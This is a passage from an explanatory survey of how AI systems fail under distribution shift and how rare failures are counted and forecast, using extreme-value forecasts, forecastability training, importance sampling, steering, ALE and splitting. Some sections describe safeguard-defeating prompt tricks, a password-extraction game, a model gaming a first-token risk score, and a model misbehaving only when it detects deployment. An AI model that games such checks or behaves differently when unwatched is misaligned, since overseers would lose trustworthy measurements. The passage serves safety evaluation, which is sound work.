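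Five years later, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that various studies had still found no method that consistently beat ordinary training on DomainBed and WILDS. But if spurious cues rarely reverse in these benchmarks, avoiding such cues does little to improve a method's score. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that on three tests built around a misleading cue, its method raised accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9%, 49.5% and 6.6%. Some older methods did worse than ordinary training on these tests, probably because they align features across data sources without checking whether those features are relevant. Specialised methods seem to help when their assumptions match the shift, but a developer may not know beforehand what the shift will be.

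Pretraining on huge collections of images and text has not removed the problem either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and the best scored only 37.9% on questions with misleading cues. In *OODBench* (2026), every vision-language model tested did significantly worse on a hard set of unfamiliar street images than on familiar ones.

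### Common and rare tasks for language models

Researchers can test language models on tasks that are about equally hard but differ in how often they appear in text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to form acronyms from seven words, using either their first letters, as people usually do, or their second letters, which is rare. In a four-word example, the first letters of "cold, open, desk, easy" spell CODE, as do the second letters of "acid, bold, idea, deer". GPT-4 was right 76% of the time with first letters and 3% with second letters.

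GPT-4 also decoded messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It scored 82% for a shift of one place and 76% for three, but only 2% for two, which is much rarer in web text. When sorting words, it scored 80% for alphabetical order and 32% for the reverse, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them. This makes it less likely that the gap for words arose because sorting backwards is harder.

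These scores are now out of date. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. It scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters, but used far more tokens on the rare version. On harder tasks, accuracy differed again. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

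A later reasoning model also did well on the ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on single words encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini decoded up to 98.4% of them, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without reasoning training, decoded between 34% and 66%, depending on the instructions. The words were short and fairly probable, so this test was easier than decoding whole sentences.

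### Programming in rare languages

Harder tests still show large gaps between performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in five obscure programming languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, each a single character. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code repositories as each of these languages. The test used 80 problems that the best models solve perfectly in Python or JavaScript. The best score in any of the five languages was about 11%, even with documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts with feedback.

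A few months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files and run programs any number of times. With this setup, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the languages. The table compares six models' scores on those four languages with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to well-known Python projects.

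| Model | Python repairs | Rare languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The three best models on Python were also the three best on the rare languages, so Python scores were somewhat useful as a guide. But the models' scores spanned less than 7 points on Python and 88 on the rare languages, and Kimi K2.5 fell from fourth to last.

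The strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing the rare language directly, then ran the results and corrected the Python. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from solving 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. A written description of the strategy hardly helped weaker models, but a library of working Python helper code raised Sonnet 4.6 from 12 problems to 64. Writing Python turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, much as the network that learned sin *x* succeeded once its new inputs resembled old ones.

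These languages are difficult partly because they are rare and partly because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. The scores don't follow the number of repositories. With tools, all six models did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, although Whitespace has about one sixteenth as many repositories.

### Rare concepts and facts

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), by Udandarao and colleagues, examined models that link images with text. Developers often call such a model "zero-shot" when it recognises a kind of object without specific training on it, but the object may well have appeared in its pretraining data. The researchers estimated how often each concept appeared in several public training sets and compared this with performance on 17 classification tests, two retrieval tests and image generation. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's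 frequency, so if ten times as many examples add 10 points, a hundred times as many add about 20.

Factual questions show a similar pattern. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small language model whose training text is public, and counted the training documents that contained each answer. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that larger models perform better on average but that failures on rare knowledge persist.

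### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

Researchers can't count documents in this way for most leading models, because the developers don't publish the training data. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as public collections of web text or the number of code repositories. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on obscure knowledge, therefore treats its findings about frequency as associations, not as measurements of any model's training data.

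The substitutes can be misleading. In the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places were by far the most common, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents. Developers may also add practice on a rare task after pretraining, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a good score comes from that practice or from an ability to generalise. If a supposedly new task was in the training data, a high score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles tasks it wasn't trained on.

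### Predicting the next shift

A line like those that Miller and colleagues found describes one set of models and one pair of distributions. Fitting it requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution, which nobody has before the shift happens. Past lines give some reason to expect that a model with better familiar accuracy will also do better after a mild shift. They don't show how much accuracy it will lose, because the slope changes from one shift to another. On probit axes, a model with 90% accuracy would fall to 81.5% on a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7, and to about 70% if the slope were 0.4. The order of the models could also reverse if the shift changed a cue they had learned to use.

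A hospital can reduce this uncertainty by labelling some of its own cases before it relies on a model. If it labels 400 random cases and the model gets about 80% of them right, it would know the model's overall accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. But a condition that affects 1% of its patients would account for only about four cases, too few to show whether the model usually misses it.

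## Counting failures and forecasting the worst case from a small test

A test of ordinary size will usually contain no examples of a failure that happens once in many thousands of uses. We can still use statistics to learn something about the failure rate. The simplest methods only count the failures in the test, while a newer one also measures how close the system came to failing.

### What a clean test shows

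Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the failure rate at which a clean test becomes a 5% fluke, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, for example, the limit is about one in 1,000. The true rate could be higher, but a test of that size would then have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

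The true rate may be far below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can suggest a higher frequency than the real one. For a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day, a limit of one in 1,000 allows up to a million failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion trials without a failure. The same arithmetic determines how far a driverless car must travel without a fatal crash before its record is informative.

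The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If graders recognise only half of a chatbot's harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The limit for a subgroup depends on the number of trials in that subgroup. If only 30 of a car's 3,000 failure-free trials took place in snow, the limit on its failure rate in snow is about one in ten.

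### The chance of meeting something new

A log of past situations also gives evidence about situations missing from it. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 unusual events from a fleet of cars into types, and 300 types occur exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next event will be of a new type is the share of events whose type occurred once, here 300/10,000, or 3%. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

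If a type has probability *p*, the chance that none of *N* events is of that type and the next one is equals *p*(1 − *p*)*ᴺ*. Summing this over all types gives the probability that the next event is of a new type. Among *N* + 1 events, the chance that a type occurs exactly once is (*N* + 1)*p*(1 − *p*)*ᴺ*, because the single occurrence can fall in any of *N* + 1 places. Summing this over all types gives the expected number of types that occur once, and dividing by *N* + 1 gives the same probability as before. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, gives this as an exact identity between expected values. In practice, people use *N* events instead of *N* + 1, which makes almost no difference in a large sample.

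The estimate requires no assumption about how many types exist or how common they are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a guarantee that holds for any distribution, with a margin of error that shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*.

Situations that occurred only once or twice may also have too little data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate the total probability of situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Suppose another 100 types in the fleet's log occurred exactly twice. Good's formula puts the combined probability of the types seen once at 2 × 100/10,000, or 2%. Adding the probability of unseen types gives about a 5% chance that the next event belongs to a type the fleet has seen at most once. Developers could use these estimates to decide how many examples of each situation to collect, or when a system should decline to act.

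The result depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide events into types. If they record every detail, each event is unique, and the estimated chance that the next one will be new is 100%. *Forking* found that, in ordinary text, estimates from training-data counts closely tracked how the rate of new continuations varied with a context's frequency, but were too low. A new type of event is also not necessarily a failure, because the system may handle it well.

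### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures treats every success alike, whether the system was nowhere near failing or only just avoided it. To capture this difference, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability *p* for each test query, which is the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate *p* by sampling many replies and finding the fraction that show the behaviour. When the behaviour is one specific sentence, they can instead calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities.

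They then forecast how high *p* will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set:

1. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, estimate *S*, the fraction of all queries that would score higher. With 1,000 test queries, *S* is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth highest.
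3. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. To find the score that one query in *n* exceeds, set *S* = 1/*n* and solve for ψ, which gives *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Convert this score back to a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

The reason to expect a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel family, log *S* is close to a straight line at high scores. The theory doesn't determine which family applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel family by analogy with how a model's loss falls during training, and then checked whether the forecasts worked. They compare the method to measuring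 a lake's temperature at several shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has *p* = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has *p* = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. A straight line in ψ means −ln *p* shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the riskiest query | *p* for the riskiest query |
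|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A test that took one reply to each of 1,000 queries would show no failures about 99.9% of the time. But if the forecast line holds, a million queries with one reply each will produce about 1.3 failures on average, with roughly a 74% chance of at least one. This can happen without any single query being very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. Jones and colleagues found in their experiments that the overall risk could be high even when no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

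The forecast also puts the average failure rate about 2,000 times below three in 1,000, the upper limit that the rule of three would give for the same failure-free test. This extra precision depends on the line continuing far beyond the data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. They divided the queries into small test sets and large deployment sets, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

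Across all combinations of test and deployment sizes, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands or more. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate, as expected when they come from a line fitted to only ten points.

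The researchers compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. Ordinary queries therefore largely determine the baseline's prediction for extreme ones. The baseline underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the new method leaned towards overestimating. Underestimates matter more for safety because they give developers false confidence.

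Two further experiments came closer to ordinary use. In one, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key piece of harmful information, whatever the exact wording. When the riskiest query's share of harmful replies rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the researchers had correctly forecast this 75% of the time. In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different instructions about its role and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

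Angell and colleagues made a related forecast using 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. They measured the risk of 30% of the queries and estimated from the results the chance that the worst of the rest would exceed various thresholds. If a fraction *F* of queries fall below a threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* exceeds it is 1 − *Fⁿ*. The estimates were reliable, but the remaining set was little more than twice as large as the measured one. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of up to 1,000, which is still much less than a forecast from a few thousand queries to a billion would require.

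Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest, or using importance sampling, which makes rare outputs common and then corrects for the change.

### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that some of the error comes from a bias in how the method places its points on the line. With 1,000 test queries, the method assumes that about 1 query in 1,000 would exceed the highest score. But the test sometimes includes a much rarer query by luck, so the average on the method's logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score the difference is small, about 1 in 105 instead of 1 in 100. The fitted line therefore shows risk rising too quickly with rarity, and the forecast is usually too high.

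This bias exists even if the true relationship is a straight line, and it grows the further you extrapolate. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the forecast is too high on average, by as much as if the deployment were 4.6 times its actual size. Estimating *S* differently can remove the average bias, but not the random error from having only ten points.

The true relationship may also be curved. A straight-line forecast is then too high if risk climbs more slowly than the line at high rarity, and too low if it climbs faster.

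A more dangerous error occurs when a small test misses a rare failure mode. Suppose that one query in 100,000 uses an unusual trick that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the trick, while a deployment of a million queries will almost certainly include it. If the test misses it, all ten points on the line come from ordinary queries, and the line shows only how risk grows among such queries. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a better forecasting method would not help. If the ordinary queries contain almost no information about how the model responds to the trick, no calculation based on them can predict the risk.

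They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

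The researchers had split the prompts at random, so distribution shift did not cause these errors. The deployment set was also only about eight times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues' misuse queries may have been easier to forecast because one model wrote all the queries on each topic from one set of instructions. Real users' prompts probably include more distinct kinds of danger.

### Training a model to fail predictably

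Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. Their method, *forecastability training*, repeatedly splits a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. After each split, it fits the line to the test set, measures how far the forecast is from the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared error.

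A model could become more predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. This happened in a trial that had no safeguards and used the same split throughout. The forecast error fell, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores a score's contribution to the update if that contribution would raise the score. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

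The first main experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, in a password game. The model was given a secret password and told never to reveal it, then received prompts designed to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that a search algorithm had optimised to make the model reveal the password. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually included at least one. On passwords not used in training, forecastability training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly eight. Training the model directly to keep the password secret cut the squared error less than 6-fold, even with a statistical correction to the forecast. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely.

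In the other experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. A test of 96 layouts usually included none of the trapped ones, while a deployment set of 1,920 almost always included some. Forecastability training cut the squared error 14-fold and also improved the agent's performance, but ordinary training for higher reward cut the error by about as much, 15-fold. Forecastability training did better only after the researchers added a correction learned from earlier forecasts, which brought its reduction to 52-fold and that of ordinary training to 26-fold.

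A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of about three on the toxic WildChat prompts. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

These results show that the predictability of rare failures depends partly on the model, which developers can change. However, the researchers built both main settings around a known rare danger and included it in training. They tested new passwords and layouts, but not new kinds of danger. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. For example, a model scored only on the first token of its reply could learn to reveal the password later in the reply. The researchers checked for this in models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained one in none.

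### When deployment queries differ from test queries

All of these methods assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Three million junctions without an error would imply an error rate of at most about one in a million. The car in the blackout example could have such a record and still err at one junction in a hundred once dead traffic lights became common. The Good-Turing estimate likewise gives the chance of a new type of event only while the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions.

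Even a tiny shift between test and deployment queries can matter when forecasting the worst case. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be as close as one likes, by two standard measures of overall distance, and their highest risk scores can still differ by an arbitrarily large amount if the deployment is big enough. Their construction adds a very risky kind of query with probability 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of deployment queries. This barely changes the distribution, but *N* queries will contain about two of the new kind. In the password game, testing only on the mildest kind of prompt and deploying on the others more than quadrupled the squared forecast error. Forecastability training still corrected most of the error, but it needed samples of the deployment prompts.

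Developers can allow for a shift if they can bound its size. If failure-causing queries are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the rule of three becomes 30/*n*, and the worst-case forecast should be extrapolated to ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for a million queries from 6.5% to about 16%. The factor of ten is difficult to justify, however. Jones and colleagues, who did not study distribution shift, suggest testing on past queries or a small public trial, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. But they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that people may start using it in new settings as its abilities grow.

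## Sampling methods that measure very rare outputs

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability of each test query, which takes a lot of computation to estimate when the behaviour is rare. If a model fails with probability *p* on a given prompt and a tester counts the failures in *n* replies, the relative error of the count is typically about 1/√(*np*). An estimate accurate to about 10% therefore takes around 100 failures, or 100/*p* replies, which is ten million replies for *p* = 10⁻⁵.

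In a harmless example from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), Qwen3-8B has to complete a Python function that checks whether a supplied secret token matches the expected one. The secure answer calls a library function designed for such comparisons, while the insecure answer uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The researchers fine-tuned the model to prefer the secure answer, but 2,000 samples from each model, original and fine-tuned, typically contained no insecure answers, so they couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Settling the question by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand samples.

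### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces this cost by drawing samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the original model produces output *y*, *q*(*y*) for the same probability under the altered version, and *h*(*y*) for a marker that equals 1 if *y* is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is a sum over all possible outputs:

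*P* = Σ *p*(*y*) *h*(*y*)

Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*y*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*P* = Σ *q*(*y*) × [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*)

The second sum is an average over outputs of the altered version, in which each failure counts as *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) instead of 1. To estimate it, one draws *n* outputs from the altered version, adds up these weights for the failures, and divides by *n*. The weights are easy to calculate because the probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, which both versions compute.

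Suppose the only failing output has a probability of 10⁻⁵ under the original model and 0.1 under the altered version. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁴. A thousand samples from the altered version will contain about 100 failures, whose weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives 10⁻⁵. The typical error of this estimate is about 9.5%, and direct sampling would need about 11 million samples to match it.

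Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate when failures take more than one form. Suppose form A has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ under the original model and form B has 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The altered model used for sampling produces form A 10% of the time and never produces form B. With more samples, the estimate converges to 2 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true rate. The estimate is correct on average only if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

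A tiny probability satisfies this condition but hardly helps in practice. If the altered version produces form B once in a million outputs, each instance has a weight of 8. The average over all batches is exactly right, but with 1,000 samples per batch, about 999 in every 1,000 batches will miss form B and give an estimate five times too low. The remaining one will give an estimate about 800 times too high.

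Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error in a formula:

(relative error)² = (1/*n*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

Here *r* is the share of the altered version's outputs that are failures, and *D* measures how much the mix of failures differs between the two versions. *D* is zero if the alteration makes every failure more likely by the same factor. In the example with one failing output, *r* is 0.1 and *D* is zero, which gives the error of 9.5%. In the example with the very rare form B, *r* is still about 0.1, but *D* is about 64,000 and the typical error is about 2,500%. A tester who sees 100 failures with identical weights would have no warning of this larger error. As Yang and colleagues point out, a batch is least likely to contain the failures that contribute most to the error.

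The problem is worse for long outputs because an output's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the altered version gives each token of a 100-token failure only 90% of its original probability, the weight of that failure is nearly 38,000.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

Research on this problem in language models began at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies ways to prevent the worst behaviour of AI systems. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used small language models with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the input was random. The researchers defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or jumbled Python code, and asked how often each would lead a model to choose a particular token.

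"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method was then limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to give useful estimates.

For importance sampling, the researchers changed the distribution of inputs instead of the model. One version used gradients to find which tokens tended to raise the target token's score at each position, and made those tokens more common there. Another took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that gave the target a high score. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

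The rival approach, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary random inputs instead of searching for inputs that produce the target. It records the activations (the numbers the network computes internally), fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token. The main version splits each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. A thousand runs yield a million artificial combinations, and 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target, and it is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

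Both versions of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, which beat direct sampling. However, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be. A developer who worries more about underestimates than false alarms might therefore prefer activation extrapolation.

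ARC still prefers to develop activation extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if someone can find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies the same reasoning to a model that misbehaves only when it detects a clue that it is in use, since testers might never find that clue.

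Activation extrapolation might also offer a new way to make failures rarer. Developers could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, they would be finding failing inputs and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Activation extrapolation needs no failing inputs to make its estimate, so training to lower that estimate could in principle reduce failures that no search has found.

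ARC has since made progress on estimates without samples, though only in a much simpler setting. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied plain networks with random, untrained weights and random inputs. They approximated the distribution of activations layer by layer, starting from the input, instead of running inputs through the network. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method beat direct sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer. These results may not carry over to trained models, because training gives weights structure that random weights lack.

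### Steering or retraining the model

For a chatbot, the more common question is how often a fixed prompt leads to a bad reply when the software samples each token at random. Angell and colleagues estimated this with importance sampling, and made the altered version of the model by *steering*, or adding a fixed vector to the model's activations as it generates text. For example, adding the average difference between a model's activations on sycophantic and ordinary answers can make it more sycophantic.

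Strong steering produces more failures but also makes the steered model less like the original, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues limited this by blending the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, which also gives every possible output a nonzero probability. They could also steer only the first few tokens and let the original model write the rest. They chose one combination of settings using a tenth of the queries, then applied it to all of them.

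The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a failure rate of around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 direct samples would have only about a 5% chance of containing a failure. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

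Building a steering vector requires examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to obtain if it is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues avoid needing examples by training the altered version. They adjust the weights of a copy of the model to raise a signal related to the failure, such as the probability of a token that the failure must include, and penalise the copy for departing too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ that depended on particular tokens appearing, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training.

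Individual estimates were still rough. For such events in the smaller model, 95% of estimates based on 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. The training signal also has to favour every important form of the failure, because the penalty can't restore a form the signal doesn't favour.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues use a different source for the altered version. When fine-tuning makes a failure rarer, the change in token probabilities shows which direction makes it more common again. Their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), reverses that change and continues past the model's starting point. It needs the token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning. At each step of writing, the amplified model gives a token the score

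log *p*(before) + α × [log *p*(before) − log *p*(after)]

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the model before fine-tuning. Suppose the odds of an insecure token against a secure one were 1 to 1,000 before fine-tuning and 1 to 10,000 after it. At α = 1 they are 1 to 100, and at α = 2 they are 1 to 10.

The researchers next look for a value of α high enough to produce many failures but not so high that nearly every output fails. They draw a small batch of outputs at each of several values and measure how far the amplified model's probabilities have moved from those of the model before fine-tuning. This doesn't require checking which outputs are failures. In the secret-token example, they chose α = 4.5 this way.

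They then draw about 1,000 outputs at the chosen value and label them. In the example, 124 of 1,024 were insecure, a rate of 12.1%. The token probabilities of those 124 outputs also reveal how quickly each would become more or less likely if α changed slightly. The average of these rates of change is the slope *s* of the logarithm of the failure rate. If the slope stays constant, the failure rate at any other value of α is

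*P*(α) = 0.121 × exp[(α − 4.5) × *s*]

With a slope of 1.5, for instance, the fine-tuned model at α = −1 would fail about 3 times in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of three, because the extrapolation covers 5.5 units of α.

Pernice and Aranguri had earlier used a similar path between a model and a less safe variant, but found the slope by labelling outputs at several points. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to identify prompts that would occasionally cause a failure. When Reichherzer and colleagues gave both methods the same number of labels, estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.11 for the line through four points and 1.35 for ALE.

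Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts for 41 combinations of model and coding task, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of them. The comparison included only cases in which direct sampling had found at least five failures, so it is weaker evidence of ALE's accuracy for rarer failures. ALE also reduces labelling more than it reduces sampling. On the short coding tasks, it generated 50,200 outputs but needed labels for only 14,300, while importance sampling with a labelled search for the best α needed 56,100 labelled outputs.

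For these short tasks, most failures took a single form, and importance sampling was slightly more accurate than ALE. When the model had to write whole functions, missing forms became a problem. One fine-tuned model failed about 12 times in 100,000, but the amplified sample contained none of its known failing programs. Importance sampling with that sample gave an estimate about 77 times too low, whereas ALE's was 1.3 times too high. In another case, one unusual failure with a large weight made the importance-sampling estimate 11 times too high.

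ALE is less sensitive to missing forms because it extrapolates a trend instead of adding up weights, but its worst estimates were still too low by a factor of eight and too high by a factor of five. The theory does not require the logarithm of the failure rate to follow a straight line. All the tests used versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, and fairly short pieces of code.

### Splitting

*Splitting methods* need no altered model. They write a rare probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose a failure lies beyond five stages, and a sample that has reached one stage has a 10% chance of reaching the next. The probability of failure is then

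*P* = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

One can start 1,000 samples, keep the roughly 100 that reach the first stage, copy them to get back to 1,000, and let each copy continue at random. Repeating this at every stage takes about 5,000 partial samples in total. Under ideal conditions, the typical error is about 21%. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million complete samples to be as accurate.

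*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to text. The method pauses many half-written replies at regular intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, ten copies of a reply with a weight of 0.001 would each have a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is the total weight of the finished replies that fail. It is correct on average however the replies are grouped, because the original model writes every token.

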